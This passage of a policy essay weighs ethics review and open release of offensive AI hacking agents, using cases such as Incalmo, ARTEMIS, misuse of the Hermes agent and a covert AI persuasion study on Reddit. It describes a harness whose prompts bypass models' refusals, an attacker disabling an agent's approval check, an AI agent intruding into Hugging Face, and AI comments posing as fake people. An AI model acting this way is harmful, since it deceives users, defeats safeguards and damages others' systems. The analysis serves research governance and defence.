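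Michael Oakes, the university's incoming research chief, had led IRBs for 20 years. He agreed that the researchers should have asked permission, but told Times Higher Education (*Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021) that applying IRB processes to computer science experiments was misguided and that the university department should oversee them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel maintainer, objected to learning only afterwards that he had been part of an experiment. The Linux Foundation, however, wanted future IRB reviews to ensure that the people under study had consented, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*.

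A board that had accepted the case could have required permission from the project's leaders, and could also have refused to waive consent. The researchers' explanation for their secrecy addressed only whether the study was practicable without a waiver. The conference committee believed a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as useful scientifically.

Better review would have protected the maintainers, but it probably would not have changed what the researchers could publish about the technique, because a simulated experiment could have produced the same explanation of how to hide flaws in small patches. The board was not responsible for judging whether that explanation would help attackers more than defenders. The conference has since created an ethics committee that can reject a paper even if an IRB has approved the study.

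### Switzerland and the Reddit study

Researchers outside the United States may have no equivalent of an IRB. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that review elsewhere may be optional or required only with certain funding. In Switzerland, the federal Human Research Act requires a cantonal ethics committee to approve research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. Most social and computing research falls outside that law, so any review usually comes from a university committee.

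A University of Zurich study of AI persuasion shows the difference between advice and approval. The study took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, where users post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, without telling users that they were part of an experiment or that the comments were machine-written.

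The study compared three versions of the system. One answered the original post using only the post's text. Another also received a profile of the post's author, with attributes such as age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views that a second model had estimated from earlier posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas. A researcher checked each comment before posting it, so the system was not fully autonomous. In some of the posted comments, the system still posed as a person with a false history, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor.

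The researchers reported in a draft that the personalised comments earned deltas about 18% of the time and the generic comments 17%, so personalisation added very little. Comments from the model trained on past successes earned them 9% of the time, and human commenters about 3%. The researchers did not publish the full study, which limits how far others can check the comparison with human users.

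The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024 and described the Reddit study as exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum required users to disclose AI-generated comments, but the researchers did not disclose theirs. The committee's opinion was a recommendation, and the researchers were responsible for deciding to go ahead.

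The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after it ended. The moderators complained to the university and made the study public on 26 April 2025. They objected to the lack of consent, the false identities and the profiling of users. They complained that, after the committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on users' values, the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again. They also objected to the researchers' instructions to the model, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

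The university issued the principal investigator a formal warning. It initially declined the moderators' request to block publication, saying the study offered important insights and the risks were minimal. Reddit then announced that it would make formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. In May 2025, Reddit's chief executive said the company would do more to verify that its users were human.

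The researchers would have had difficulty avoiding review under the Common Rule because they communicated with individuals, analysed their responses and concealed the study's purpose. The exemption for harmless tasks would have required participants to agree in advance. The publicly visible posts might have qualified for an exemption on their own, but the replies to them would not have. A US board could have refused approval, and the researchers would have needed its approval before changing the design. The outcome would still have depended largely on whether the board considered the deception a minimal risk and waived consent.

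A binding decision might therefore have prevented the experiment on Reddit, along with the results and logs it produced. But it would not have settled whether the university should release software that profiles people and writes persuasive replies to them, because the group could have built the same software and tested it on consenting volunteers with a board's approval. The researchers withheld their paper after complaints about how they had treated Reddit's users, rather than after assessing what others might do with the system.

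### Consulting a board when an agent can reach the internet

Happe and Cito recommend broader criteria for ethics review of offensive agents. They advise researchers to involve an ethics board if a study includes people or targets someone else's systems, even if everyone has consented. They would also involve a board if the agent communicates with its target over the public internet, because it could accidentally affect people who never agreed to the test.

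Four of the nine papers that Happe and Cito thought could have benefited from review met this condition. In each, the agent contacted a system set up for practice or testing. They worried that the agent might go on to other systems, not that it would harm this one. The escapes from security tests disclosed in 2026 make this a practical concern for universities too.

The proposal goes beyond the Common Rule, since a bystander does not become a human subject just because an agent is connected to the internet. A university could still adopt the proposal as internal policy. Federal agencies can also require research outside the Common Rule to comply with some or all of the rule, so a funder could make consultation a condition of a grant.

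Such a policy would need a more precise definition of internet access. An agent may attack a machine in the same room while sending every request to a hosted model over the internet. If its only outside connection is a restricted channel to the model provider, the risk to bystanders is smaller than if it can open any address. A rule based only on the target's location would miss an agent that attacks a local machine but has unrestricted access to the web. A better test would be which outside systems the agent can technically reach, regardless of its instructions.

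The main objection is that boards lack the expertise to judge the answer. The conference committee in the Linux case warned that many ethical problems in computer security may be completely unfamiliar to IRBs. Sri Ramulu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from earlier research, which found that boards work across many disciplines and may decline security cases for lack of jurisdiction or expertise. A board that does not understand network isolation may approve a weak design or delay a safe one. Reviews can also be slow and expensive.

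The Common Rule lets a board invite specialists to help with a review, although they cannot vote. A security engineer from outside the research group could examine the network while the board considers who might be affected and whether they have consented. Finding an independent engineer would be harder at a small university, where the only available expert may be a close colleague of the principal investigator. Oakes prefers oversight within the department, where reviewers would probably know more about the technology but also have closer ties to the researchers.

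Consultation still seems worthwhile when an offensive agent has broad internet access. Happe and Cito found that 49 of the 54 papers described at least one control to protect the experiment, such as a sandbox or human confirmation, but only 18 described more than one. A reviewer does not need deep knowledge of language models to ask what would stop the agent if its only barrier failed. For an agent on a sealed network, a short technical check by someone outside the group would probably be more useful than a full IRB review.

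The trigger for review concerns accidents during the experiment, so it offers little protection against misuse after release. Happe and colleagues suggest that boards with a specific mandate could assess the risk of misuse before publication, which would amount to a separate review.

A group that consults an ordinary board should describe the experiment in enough detail for a non-specialist to follow it. The application should list the systems and people the agent could reach, the permissions the group has obtained, the data it will log and the controls that limit the agent's access. It should also name the person who can stop a run and explain how the group will notify outsiders if something goes wrong. If the researchers later connect the agent to a live service, give it new tools or replace its model, they should ask the board whether its earlier decision still applies.

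## Estimating how much risk the release would add

Most people who might misuse a university's agent can already pay for a commercial model, download an open-weight one or run a harness that somebody else has published. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond that of the tools already available. An agent with alarming abilities may add little risk if similar agents are easy to find, but even a modest improvement may add a lot if it enables many people to carry out attacks they previously could not.

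In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk of models with downloadable weights, compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

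### The six steps, adapted to an agent

An agent needs a different comparison because its model is often public already. If a group writes a harness for someone else's model, the release adds only the harness. The group should therefore compare the model in the new harness with the same model in the best harness already available, rather than with the bare model, which a serious attacker would not use.

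| Step | Question about an open model | Question about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | Who would run the agent, against which targets, and what could they do unaided? |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm occurs without open models? | What can the same people do with public models, public harnesses and older tools? |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm, including laws? | Would security updates, network monitoring or the model provider's refusals stop the agent? |
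| Evidence of added risk | What does the open model add to the existing risk, given those defences? | How much more can the same model do with the new harness? |
| Ease of defending | How could defenders respond to the new risk? | Can defenders fix the weaknesses, or use the agent themselves, before attackers adopt it? |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions does the estimate depend on? | Would a stronger, cheaper or less restricted model change the answer? |

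The estimate has to address a specific threat, because openness can add a lot of risk for one kind of misuse and hardly any for another. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches for security flaws. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and many of the models could run on a phone or laptop.

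They published their finding on security flaws in February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep their advantage as models improved. Happe and colleagues now argue that offensive agents favour attackers in the short term, though they may eventually make good security testing more widely available. A group releasing an agent today can reuse the earlier method but not the finding.

A group choosing between public code and gated access should also estimate the difference in risk between those two options, not between publishing the code and releasing nothing. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a restricted release is safe, because users can get around the safeguards on hosted models too.

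### Incalmo with and without the harness

Incalmo, a harness from Carnegie Mellon University, is a good case for the six steps because its developers measured what it added. They built it for red teaming, in which testers imitate an attacker to find gaps in an organisation's defences. In most earlier systems, the model wrote each command. With Incalmo, the model chooses a broad task, such as scanning part of the network, and conventional software carries it out. The harness also tracks what the agent has found and which machines it controls.

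*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) created 40 test networks, some modelled on reports of real breaches, with 22 to 50 machines each. The agent had five attempts at each network, each lasting up to 75 minutes. A network counted as compromised if the agent obtained at least one critical asset, such as a sensitive database, in any attempt.

In the later version of the paper, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model compromised 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo and three with the best alternative harness the researchers had tested. That alternative was a simple command-line set-up, but an expert at a leading model company had helped write its prompt, so the researchers had not deliberately chosen a weak comparison.

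Success in any of five attempts is a generous measure, but Incalmo also did better on stricter ones. It succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, and the alternative did so on none. Incalmo obtained at least half of the critical assets in 21 networks and all of them in nine, while the alternative never obtained more than 24%.

The researchers then tried to find the source of the improvement, using ten of the networks. With Incalmo, each of ten models compromised six to nine of these networks. Smaller models with Incalmo together compromised nine, while larger models with the simpler harness compromised two. When the researchers removed the broad tasks and left the models a menu of individual actions, no model compromised any network. In a separate trial on three networks, they replaced all the conventional task software with agents driven by Sonnet 3.5, and every attack failed.

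These results count against the argument used to defend releasing Cochise, that a harness's offensive capability comes from the underlying models. With models from 2024 and 2025, most of the difference between failure and success on these networks came from Incalmo's code. Stronger models may since have made some of that code unnecessary. A group could check this by repeating the comparison with current models before its own release.

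The gap between 37 and three measures added capability, not added harm. The test networks had no defenders and contained only known flaws. Skilled human attackers can already break into networks of this kind, so Incalmo would probably give the most help to people who can install software but could not plan such an attack themselves. Cost would deter few of them, since a successful attack used at most $15 in model fees and took between 12 and 54 minutes.

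Model providers offered some protection at the time. Singer and colleagues could not test some of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, because a safeguard blocked the attacks. They obtained meaningful results only with closed models, so an attacker could not yet have avoided the providers' oversight by switching to an open-weight model.

Singer and colleagues released everything: the harness, the prompts and the test networks. They told leading model providers about the results beforehand so that they could watch for similar use or add safeguards. In their ethics statement, they acknowledged that attackers could use Incalmo, but argued that security tools of this kind have tended to help defenders more than attackers, that earlier offensive systems were also open, and that real attackers were already using language models.

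Their statement addresses the existing risk and partly addresses the ease of defending, since companies can run Incalmo on their own networks. It is less helpful on the threat because "bad actors" could mean a government intelligence service, for which Incalmo would add little, or a teenager, for whom it might add a lot.

They also describe Incalmo's risks as similar to those of earlier tools, which is hard to reconcile with their main result. If the earlier systems failed on almost every network, their safety record is a poor guide to a system that succeeds on almost every one. The description is fair about the kind of harm but not the amount. Other papers are likely to have the same problem, because authors have good reason to emphasize their agent's improvement over earlier work in the results and play it down in the ethics statement. A reviewer who wants to estimate the marginal risk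 should start with the results.

### The Illinois study and its critics

A comparison can also exaggerate what an agent adds. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested agents on 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are security flaws that are publicly known but not yet fixed on every system. They reproduced the flaws in an isolated environment, then gave each agent a public description of each flaw and five attempts to exploit it.

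The agent succeeded on 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its success rate per attempt was 40%. It failed on every flaw with GPT-3.5 and with eight open models. Two widely used security scanners also succeeded on none, although they could not test for several of the flaws. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%).

Fang and colleagues estimated that the agent cost $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert. They withheld the prompt for ethical reasons but offered it on request. The agent needed only 91 lines of code and used a standard framework.

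The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) rejected the paper's conclusion in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. He argued that working exploits for such flaws were already public. The agent could search the web, so it might have found and adapted one instead of working out its own.

Fang and colleagues had noted that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those. The model therefore probably had not memorised the answers, but the agent could have found them through a web search. The drop to 7% without descriptions does not settle the dispute, because a sharp fall would be expected under either explanation. The agent had to find the flaw for itself, but it also had no name to search for.

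Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them, which fits Rohlf's explanation slightly better. If it could write exploits unaided, it should arguably have managed more. However, the descriptions may also have contained technical details that it needed.

The marginal risk depends on which explanation is right. An agent that can work out an exploit from a short description gives attackers something new each time a flaw becomes public, whereas one that finds exploits on the web saves them some searching. The researchers could have tested which explanation was right by repeating the tests without web search, or by choosing flaws for which no public exploit existed.

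Withholding the prompt made it harder for outsiders to run that check. It probably did little to stop attackers, because anyone able to write 91 lines of code could also write a prompt.

Models can now write exploits for recently patched flaws. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent security updates for Firefox, and the model built eight working exploits without human help. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws had taken a month or more to exploit. Anthropic points out that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Releasing the Illinois agent now would add almost no risk, because anyone with a current model already has a better starting point.

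### How long until others build the same thing

Withholding an agent seldom keeps it out of other people's hands forever. Usually it delays them until someone else builds and publishes an equivalent. This suggests a simple estimate:

**added harm ≈ extra rate of harm × replication time**

The extra rate is the number of additional harmful incidents the release would cause each month while no equivalent agent is available. The replication time is the number of months before someone else would publish one. Strictly, the added harm is the difference between the rates of harm with and without the release, summed over time. Multiplying the extra rate by the replication time approximates this well if the difference stays fairly constant until an equivalent appears and then drops to zero.

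Suppose releasing a harness would lead to one extra successful intrusion a month until someone else published a similar one. The release would add about half an intrusion if that happened two weeks later, and 18 if it took 18 months. The table repeats the calculation for rates ten times lower and ten times higher. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Extra intrusions per month | Total if replication takes two weeks | Total if replication takes 18 months |
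|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 5 | 180 |

A hundredfold error in the rate changes the total by about five intrusions if replication takes two weeks, and by about 178 if it takes 18 months. A group whose agent is easy to copy can therefore make a reasonable decision with only a rough idea of the rate, but if the agent is hard to copy, the decision depends on the rate.

The rate is also harder to estimate. It depends on how many people who could not otherwise attack anyone would use the agent, how often they would use it and how often they would get past real defences. Neither Singer and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues measured any of these.

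The Illinois agent was so small that a competent programmer could probably have rebuilt it within days. Incalmo would take longer because so much of its capability comes from purpose-built software, although its paper explains the design. A group can estimate the replication time for its own agent by giving the draft paper to a capable colleague outside the project and timing how long it takes them to build a working copy. The group can also look for similar projects that are close to release.

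That test suits deciding whether to release code alongside a paper, because attackers can read the paper either way. If the group is deciding whether to publish the design at all, it should estimate how long others would take to come up with the idea independently, which will usually be longer.

Replication times also differ between attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attackers who built their own framework around Claude Code, a commercial programming agent. Such attackers have little need for a university's harness. Less skilled attackers have to wait until somebody publishes one, because a private copy held by an intelligence service does not help them. The research group should therefore make a separate estimate for each kind of attacker it identified in the first step.

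The rate may also change over time. It falls as organisations fix the flaws an agent can exploit, and it can rise when a stronger model makes an old harness more effective. A release may help other developers build the next harness sooner, so some of its effects may continue after an equivalent appears.

The formula works better for frequent, limited harms than for rare disasters. If an agent could help someone cause an epidemic, multiplying a tiny monthly rate by a short replication time might give a reassuringly small number of expected incidents, even though one incident could kill a great many people. For such an agent, the group should also multiply by the severity of an incident and treat the result with great caution, because nobody can estimate such a small rate reliably.

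### Recorded misuse of open harnesses

Incident reports provide some evidence about the rate. They show that attackers use open harnesses, but seldom show what the same attackers would have done without them.

In July 2026, the security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko discovered a server that an attacker had left open to the public. It held stolen passwords, attack software and logs from Hermes, a general-purpose open-source agent (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*). The attacker had turned off the setting that makes Hermes ask for approval before it runs risky commands. Hermes then explored the network of Thailand's Ministry of Finance, looked for ways to gain more control and searched folders that contained personnel records.

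The attacker had compromised several of the ministry's systems. Hunt.io and Diachenko found no evidence that any files had left the network. They could not determine how the attacker first got in, so it is unclear whether Hermes made the break-in possible or only saved the attacker work afterwards. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the ministry had not publicly acknowledged the incident, and identifies the maker of Hermes as Nous Research, an AI company.

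Another attack with Hermes gives a better idea of what the harness contributed. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the files of an attacker who had connected Hermes to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Given a single instruction, the agent looked for vulnerable systems, downloaded public exploits and tried to use them. When one approach failed, it researched others and chose a more promising flaw. Every autonomous attempt failed because the targets' settings happened to block the exploits.

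The same attacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes, but the confirmed damage did not depend on it. Unit 42 also thinks the agent only narrowly failed, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable.

The attacker had also tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker probably chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive.

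A more serious attack on Taiwan's government followed in August. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the attacker combined Hermes with OpenClaw, another open-source agent, and added software to coordinate up to eight agents at once. The operation reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack, but the claim that its autonomy was unprecedented came from Dream Security, an Israeli security company.

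Hermes and OpenClaw are general-purpose agents, but attackers have also taken an interest in harnesses designed for security testing, sometimes very soon after their release. One example is HexStrike AI, which connects models to more than 150 security tools. The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers were trying to use it on recently disclosed flaws shortly after its release. Some of the evidence was weaker, though. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes posts on criminal forums in which alleged attackers discussed the software. iTnews names its developer as Mohammad Osama, who released the code on GitHub.

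Other figures indicate interest in a harness but don't measure the harm it caused. TechRadar's *A mysterious Chinese AI pentesting tool has appeared online* reports about 10,000 downloads of Villager, from the Chinese company Cyberspike, and says attackers were likely among the users. SC Media reported that at least 21 internet addresses ran CyberStrikeAI over five weeks in early 2026, and that the early targets included firewalls and similar devices.

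At least one misused harness came from academic research. Cisco Talos, the network company's security research arm, found that a criminal group called UAT-10147 had used PentestGPT in attacks on web servers. The group was after data and fraudulent search rankings, and its target list contained roughly 170,000 web addresses, according to CyberInsider. Deng, Liu and colleagues had presented the system in *PentestGPT* (2024), a paper at a major security conference. Several of them worked at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and most of the others were at universities or public research institutes.

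This case shows that criminals will use academic software, but not that PentestGPT made them much more dangerous. Talos lists PentestGPT alongside Metasploit and several other attack tools that the group used. The original version of PentestGPT suggests commands for a person to enter, so it is less autonomous than Hermes or Incalmo. Talos discovered the group in early 2026, more than two years after the first PentestGPT preprint. By then the group could have chosen from many other harnesses, so under the replication-time model, little of the harm would be due to the original release.

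None of these reports mentions Incalmo. Attackers seem to have preferred popular, well-maintained agents such as Hermes, which had more than 140,000 stars on GitHub by July 2026. An unmaintained research prototype is probably less attractive to them. If so, a research group also affects the rate of misuse after publication, because clear installation instructions and regular updates make a harness more useful to everyone, including attackers.

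Low numbers of reported attacks are hard to interpret because the record is incomplete. Investigators learned about the Thai attack, the DeepSeek attack and the criminals using PentestGPT because in each case files had been left on a publicly accessible server. In the DeepSeek case, the agent had exposed them by mistake. More careful attackers would not appear in such reports. Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is not evidence that they are safe. However, most of the reports on attacks come from companies that sell protection against them, which gives those companies a reason to publicise the threat.

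### When many small additions add up

The main objection to assessing marginal risk is that releases that each look harmless can together add a lot of risk. Suppose ten groups publish harnesses one after another, and each raises attackers' success rate by 10% compared with the harness before it. Each group can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after all ten releases the success rate is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6).

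The replication-time model has a similar weakness. If several groups are working on the same kind of agent, each can argue that withholding its version would achieve nothing because another group will publish within weeks. Each may be right, so they all publish. If all of them had held back, attackers might have had to wait a year or more for a comparable agent.

Happe and colleagues give another reason to worry about small steps, which is that attackers and defenders have unequal resources. A release that reduces the resources an attack needs can therefore be alarming even if it contains no new scientific idea. Each later group also starts from everything already published.

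Defenders of marginal assessment can reply that a group controls only its own release. If an equivalent is about to appear anyway, withholding the code prevents very little harm and gives up whatever good the release might have done. Small improvements to defensive tools add up too. It would also be strange to hold the tenth group responsible for the effects of the first nine releases.

This reply is convincing for a single group with close competitors, but less so for a funder or conference, whose rules affect many groups at once. If a conference required everyone submitting work on offensive agents to delay releasing their code by six months, the relevant comparison would be between the whole field waiting and not waiting. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can show a need for coordination but cannot bring it about.

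A group can make the problem visible by comparing its agent with both the best harness available on the day of release and the best one available at a fixed earlier date, such as a year before. If the agent adds little in both comparisons, the case for low marginal risk is strong. If it adds little to today's tools but a lot to last year's, the field is moving quickly, and a funder or conference should know that before it accepts "similar tools already exist" as an answer.

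The argument that an equivalent system is already public is weakest for the first group to release one. Singer and colleagues could not have made it, because they found that existing systems compromised hardly any of their test networks. A first release also affects how soon the next system appears, because other developers can start from its code.

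## Weighing what open release would give

Withholding an agent prevents some misuse, but it also keeps the agent from people who would use it well. Researchers usually defend open release by saying that it makes results reproducible, helps defenders, lets outsiders check AI companies' claims, gives poorer institutions access and helps train students. Gated access, in which a group shares the agent only with vetted people under agreed conditions, would preserve some of these benefits. Those benefits are reasons to share the agent, but not to let anyone download it.

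### ARTEMIS on a live university network

ARTEMIS is a harness for penetration testing, developed mainly at Stanford University. A supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, which can investigate several machines at once. Another component tries to reproduce each suspected flaw before reporting it. When a session ends, the harness summarises its progress and starts a new one, so it can keep working for many hours.

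*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ARTEMIS with ten professional testers and several existing agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) identifies it as Stanford's computer science network. Seven of the network's 12 sections were open to the internet, and testers reached the other five through a private connection. Every tester had an account with a student's permissions. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked actively for up to ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

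Valid findings earned points for technical difficulty and severity. False reports earned nothing, but the researchers did not deduct points for them either.

| Tester | Rank | Valid findings | Valid share of reports | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | About $60 (typical rate) |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 9 | 82% | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 7 | 6 | 55% | $18 |
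| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 11 | 4 | 57% | Not reported |
| CyAgent, an earlier research harness, with GPT-5 | 15 | 4 | 80% | Not reported |

The version that came second beat nine of the ten professionals, but it cost almost as much per hour as a professional. The $18 version beat five of them, and five of its 11 reports were false or duplicates. Anyone arguing for release therefore cannot cite the second-place result and the lower price as if they belonged to the same version.

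Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and a harness called MAPTA refused the task. Incalmo had compromised 37 of 40 test networks in its developers' own study, but here it stalled while still exploring the network. Success on purpose-built networks may therefore be a poor guide to what a harness can do on a real one.

The comparison has limits too. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few testers for a meaningful statistical test. The university's IT staff knew about the exercise and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Professional tests also tend to last one or two weeks, which gives people more time to follow up on what they find.

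Someone who downloads ARTEMIS gets the harness without the people who supervised it during the study. An institutional review board approved the study. A member of the research team watched every agent session, and someone from the IT department monitored the network. The team could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. The rules prohibited destructive actions and phishing, and the researchers saw no agent leave the permitted network. The university fixed all the confirmed flaws before publication.

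According to Stanford Trinity's *ARTEMIS*, the code is public under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, and users supply their own access to a model. Lin and colleagues released it before ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, published their paper in 2026. They give four reasons for the release: such agents help defenders as well as attackers, the added risk is minimal because similar tools exist and are easy to build, regulators need evidence, and research should be transparent and reproducible.

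The claim of minimal added risk is hard to reconcile with the results. Existing harnesses did much worse on this network, and ARTEMIS got Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 to do work they had refused to do in other harnesses. The researchers attribute the difference to the design of the harness and its prompts. The release therefore includes a guardrail bypass, a way to get a model to do what its safety training would otherwise make it refuse.

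ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench, a standard set of security puzzles, and CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%. A group that estimated marginal risk from Cybench alone would have concluded that the new harness added almost nothing.

As for the regulators, they could have read the results without the code.

### Whether defenders need a public copy

Lin and colleagues hope that ARTEMIS will make security testing affordable. A year of full-time use at $18 an hour would cost about $38,000, while an average US penetration tester earns about $125,000. Lin and colleagues argue that human testers are too expensive to employ continuously and that many organisations cannot access the commercial autonomous tools.

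Stanford benefited from the agent without a public release, because its IT staff could fix what the testers found. The research group could offer other universities the same service, or give their security teams the code under an agreement. Either option would be slower than publishing the code and would help only defenders who knew to ask.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, achieved a much larger defensive gain with restricted access. It fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of them. Anthropic was withholding the model from the public but had given Mozilla early access, according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Mozilla's engineers ran the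 model in their own harness, which they describe in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The gain therefore did not depend on a public model or on anyone else's published harness.

Some of the increase came earlier. Mozilla had fixed 61 flaws in February and 76 in March, according to monthly figures reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison. Its engineers had also used Claude Opus 4.6 to find many previously unknown flaws. Anthropic sold that model to the public but did not release its weights, so the company could still monitor its use.

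The number of fixes is also an imperfect measure of safety. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as highly severe, but an attacker would usually have to combine several to take over the browser. More than 100 people contributed code, which a small volunteer project could not have matched, and such a project might not have received an invitation from Anthropic. Mozilla advises other developers to start with whatever models they can already get. It says a harness may be reusable, but the system for sorting and fixing flaws has to suit each project. A published harness could therefore save a small project some of the work, but not most of it.

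Hugging Face had the opposite experience after an OpenAI agent broke into its network in July 2026. Its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send any of the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

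The case quickly became part of a political argument. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, cited it as a reason not to limit American models, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face drew the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, and stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

OpenAI added Hugging Face to its vetted access programme only after the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026). If it had done so earlier, the responders might have had a hosted model that worked. But a provider cannot know who will need help next, and the responders would still have had to send the credentials to an outside company.

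This is good evidence for open-weight models, but weaker evidence for publishing an offensive harness. Hugging Face needed a capable general model that it could run privately. ARTEMIS, as released, is designed for users with an account at a hosted model service, so a defender who ran it would again depend on the provider's rules. The developers could adapt it to work with a local model, but attackers could then also use it without the provider's monitoring.

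### The attackers' head start

Finding a flaw protects an organisation only if someone fixes it. Organisations took a median of 43 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, up from 32 a year earlier, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. *The Remediation Paradox* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that the share of these flaws that organisations fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. Attackers may now need only hours to start exploiting a known flaw, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

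If a released agent helped attackers and defenders find the same flaw on the same day, attackers would have about six weeks to exploit it at the median organisation before it was repaired. Faster discovery does not shorten that period unless it also speeds up repair. This delay supports the view of Happe and colleagues that attackers will gain first, although they think better defensive AI may later restore the balance.

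Firefox is an exception because Mozilla can write a fix and distribute it to users itself. Most organisations have to wait for a supplier's patch, test it and install it on many machines. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

The delay also depends on the kind of flaw. Several of ARTEMIS's most serious findings involved machines that still had their factory passwords. An administrator can change a password in minutes, and Lin and colleagues rated this among the easiest repairs. An agent that checks an organisation's own settings may therefore help defenders sooner than one that writes exploits for flaws in widely used software. But it protects only the organisations that run it, and attackers can use it against the rest.

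### Reproducing results and checking company claims

Other researchers need the code to verify some results but not others. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a researcher who tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. It also cites a 2018 study in which researchers asked for the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

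The *Science* figure suggests that the simplest form of gated access, in which authors promise to share material on request, is unreliable. They may ignore the request, lose the files or change jobs. An archive or university office that holds a complete copy and has to answer requests by a deadline would be more reliable. Under that arrangement, a sceptic could have checked the Illinois study without its prompt becoming public.

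Publishing ARTEMIS did not make its main experiment reproducible, because the university has fixed the flaws and nobody else can copy the network as it was. Lin and colleagues plan to build replicas of such environments for later studies. In the meantime, others can use the code to run the agent on different networks, which is useful but is a new experiment. A few independent groups with gated access could do this, and a conference that expects shared code could accept their confirmation instead.

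Independent researchers can also use a strong harness to check what AI companies conclude about their own models. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Cybench, Incalmo and another benchmark, and judged that current models could not yet substantially increase catastrophic cyberattacks. Jones argues that such tests underestimate what models can do, because ARTEMIS found critical flaws on a real network using older ones. Gray Swan, which published Jones's article, sells security testing for AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Finding factory passwords on a university network also does not show that a model could cause a catastrophe. But the results do suggest that a company should test its models with the best harness it can find.

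Evaluators could do this work with a gated copy if the university controlled access, but if the AI company did, it could exclude its critics. Public release would stop the company from denying critics the harness, though evaluators would still need its permission to use its hosted models.

### Poorer institutions and students

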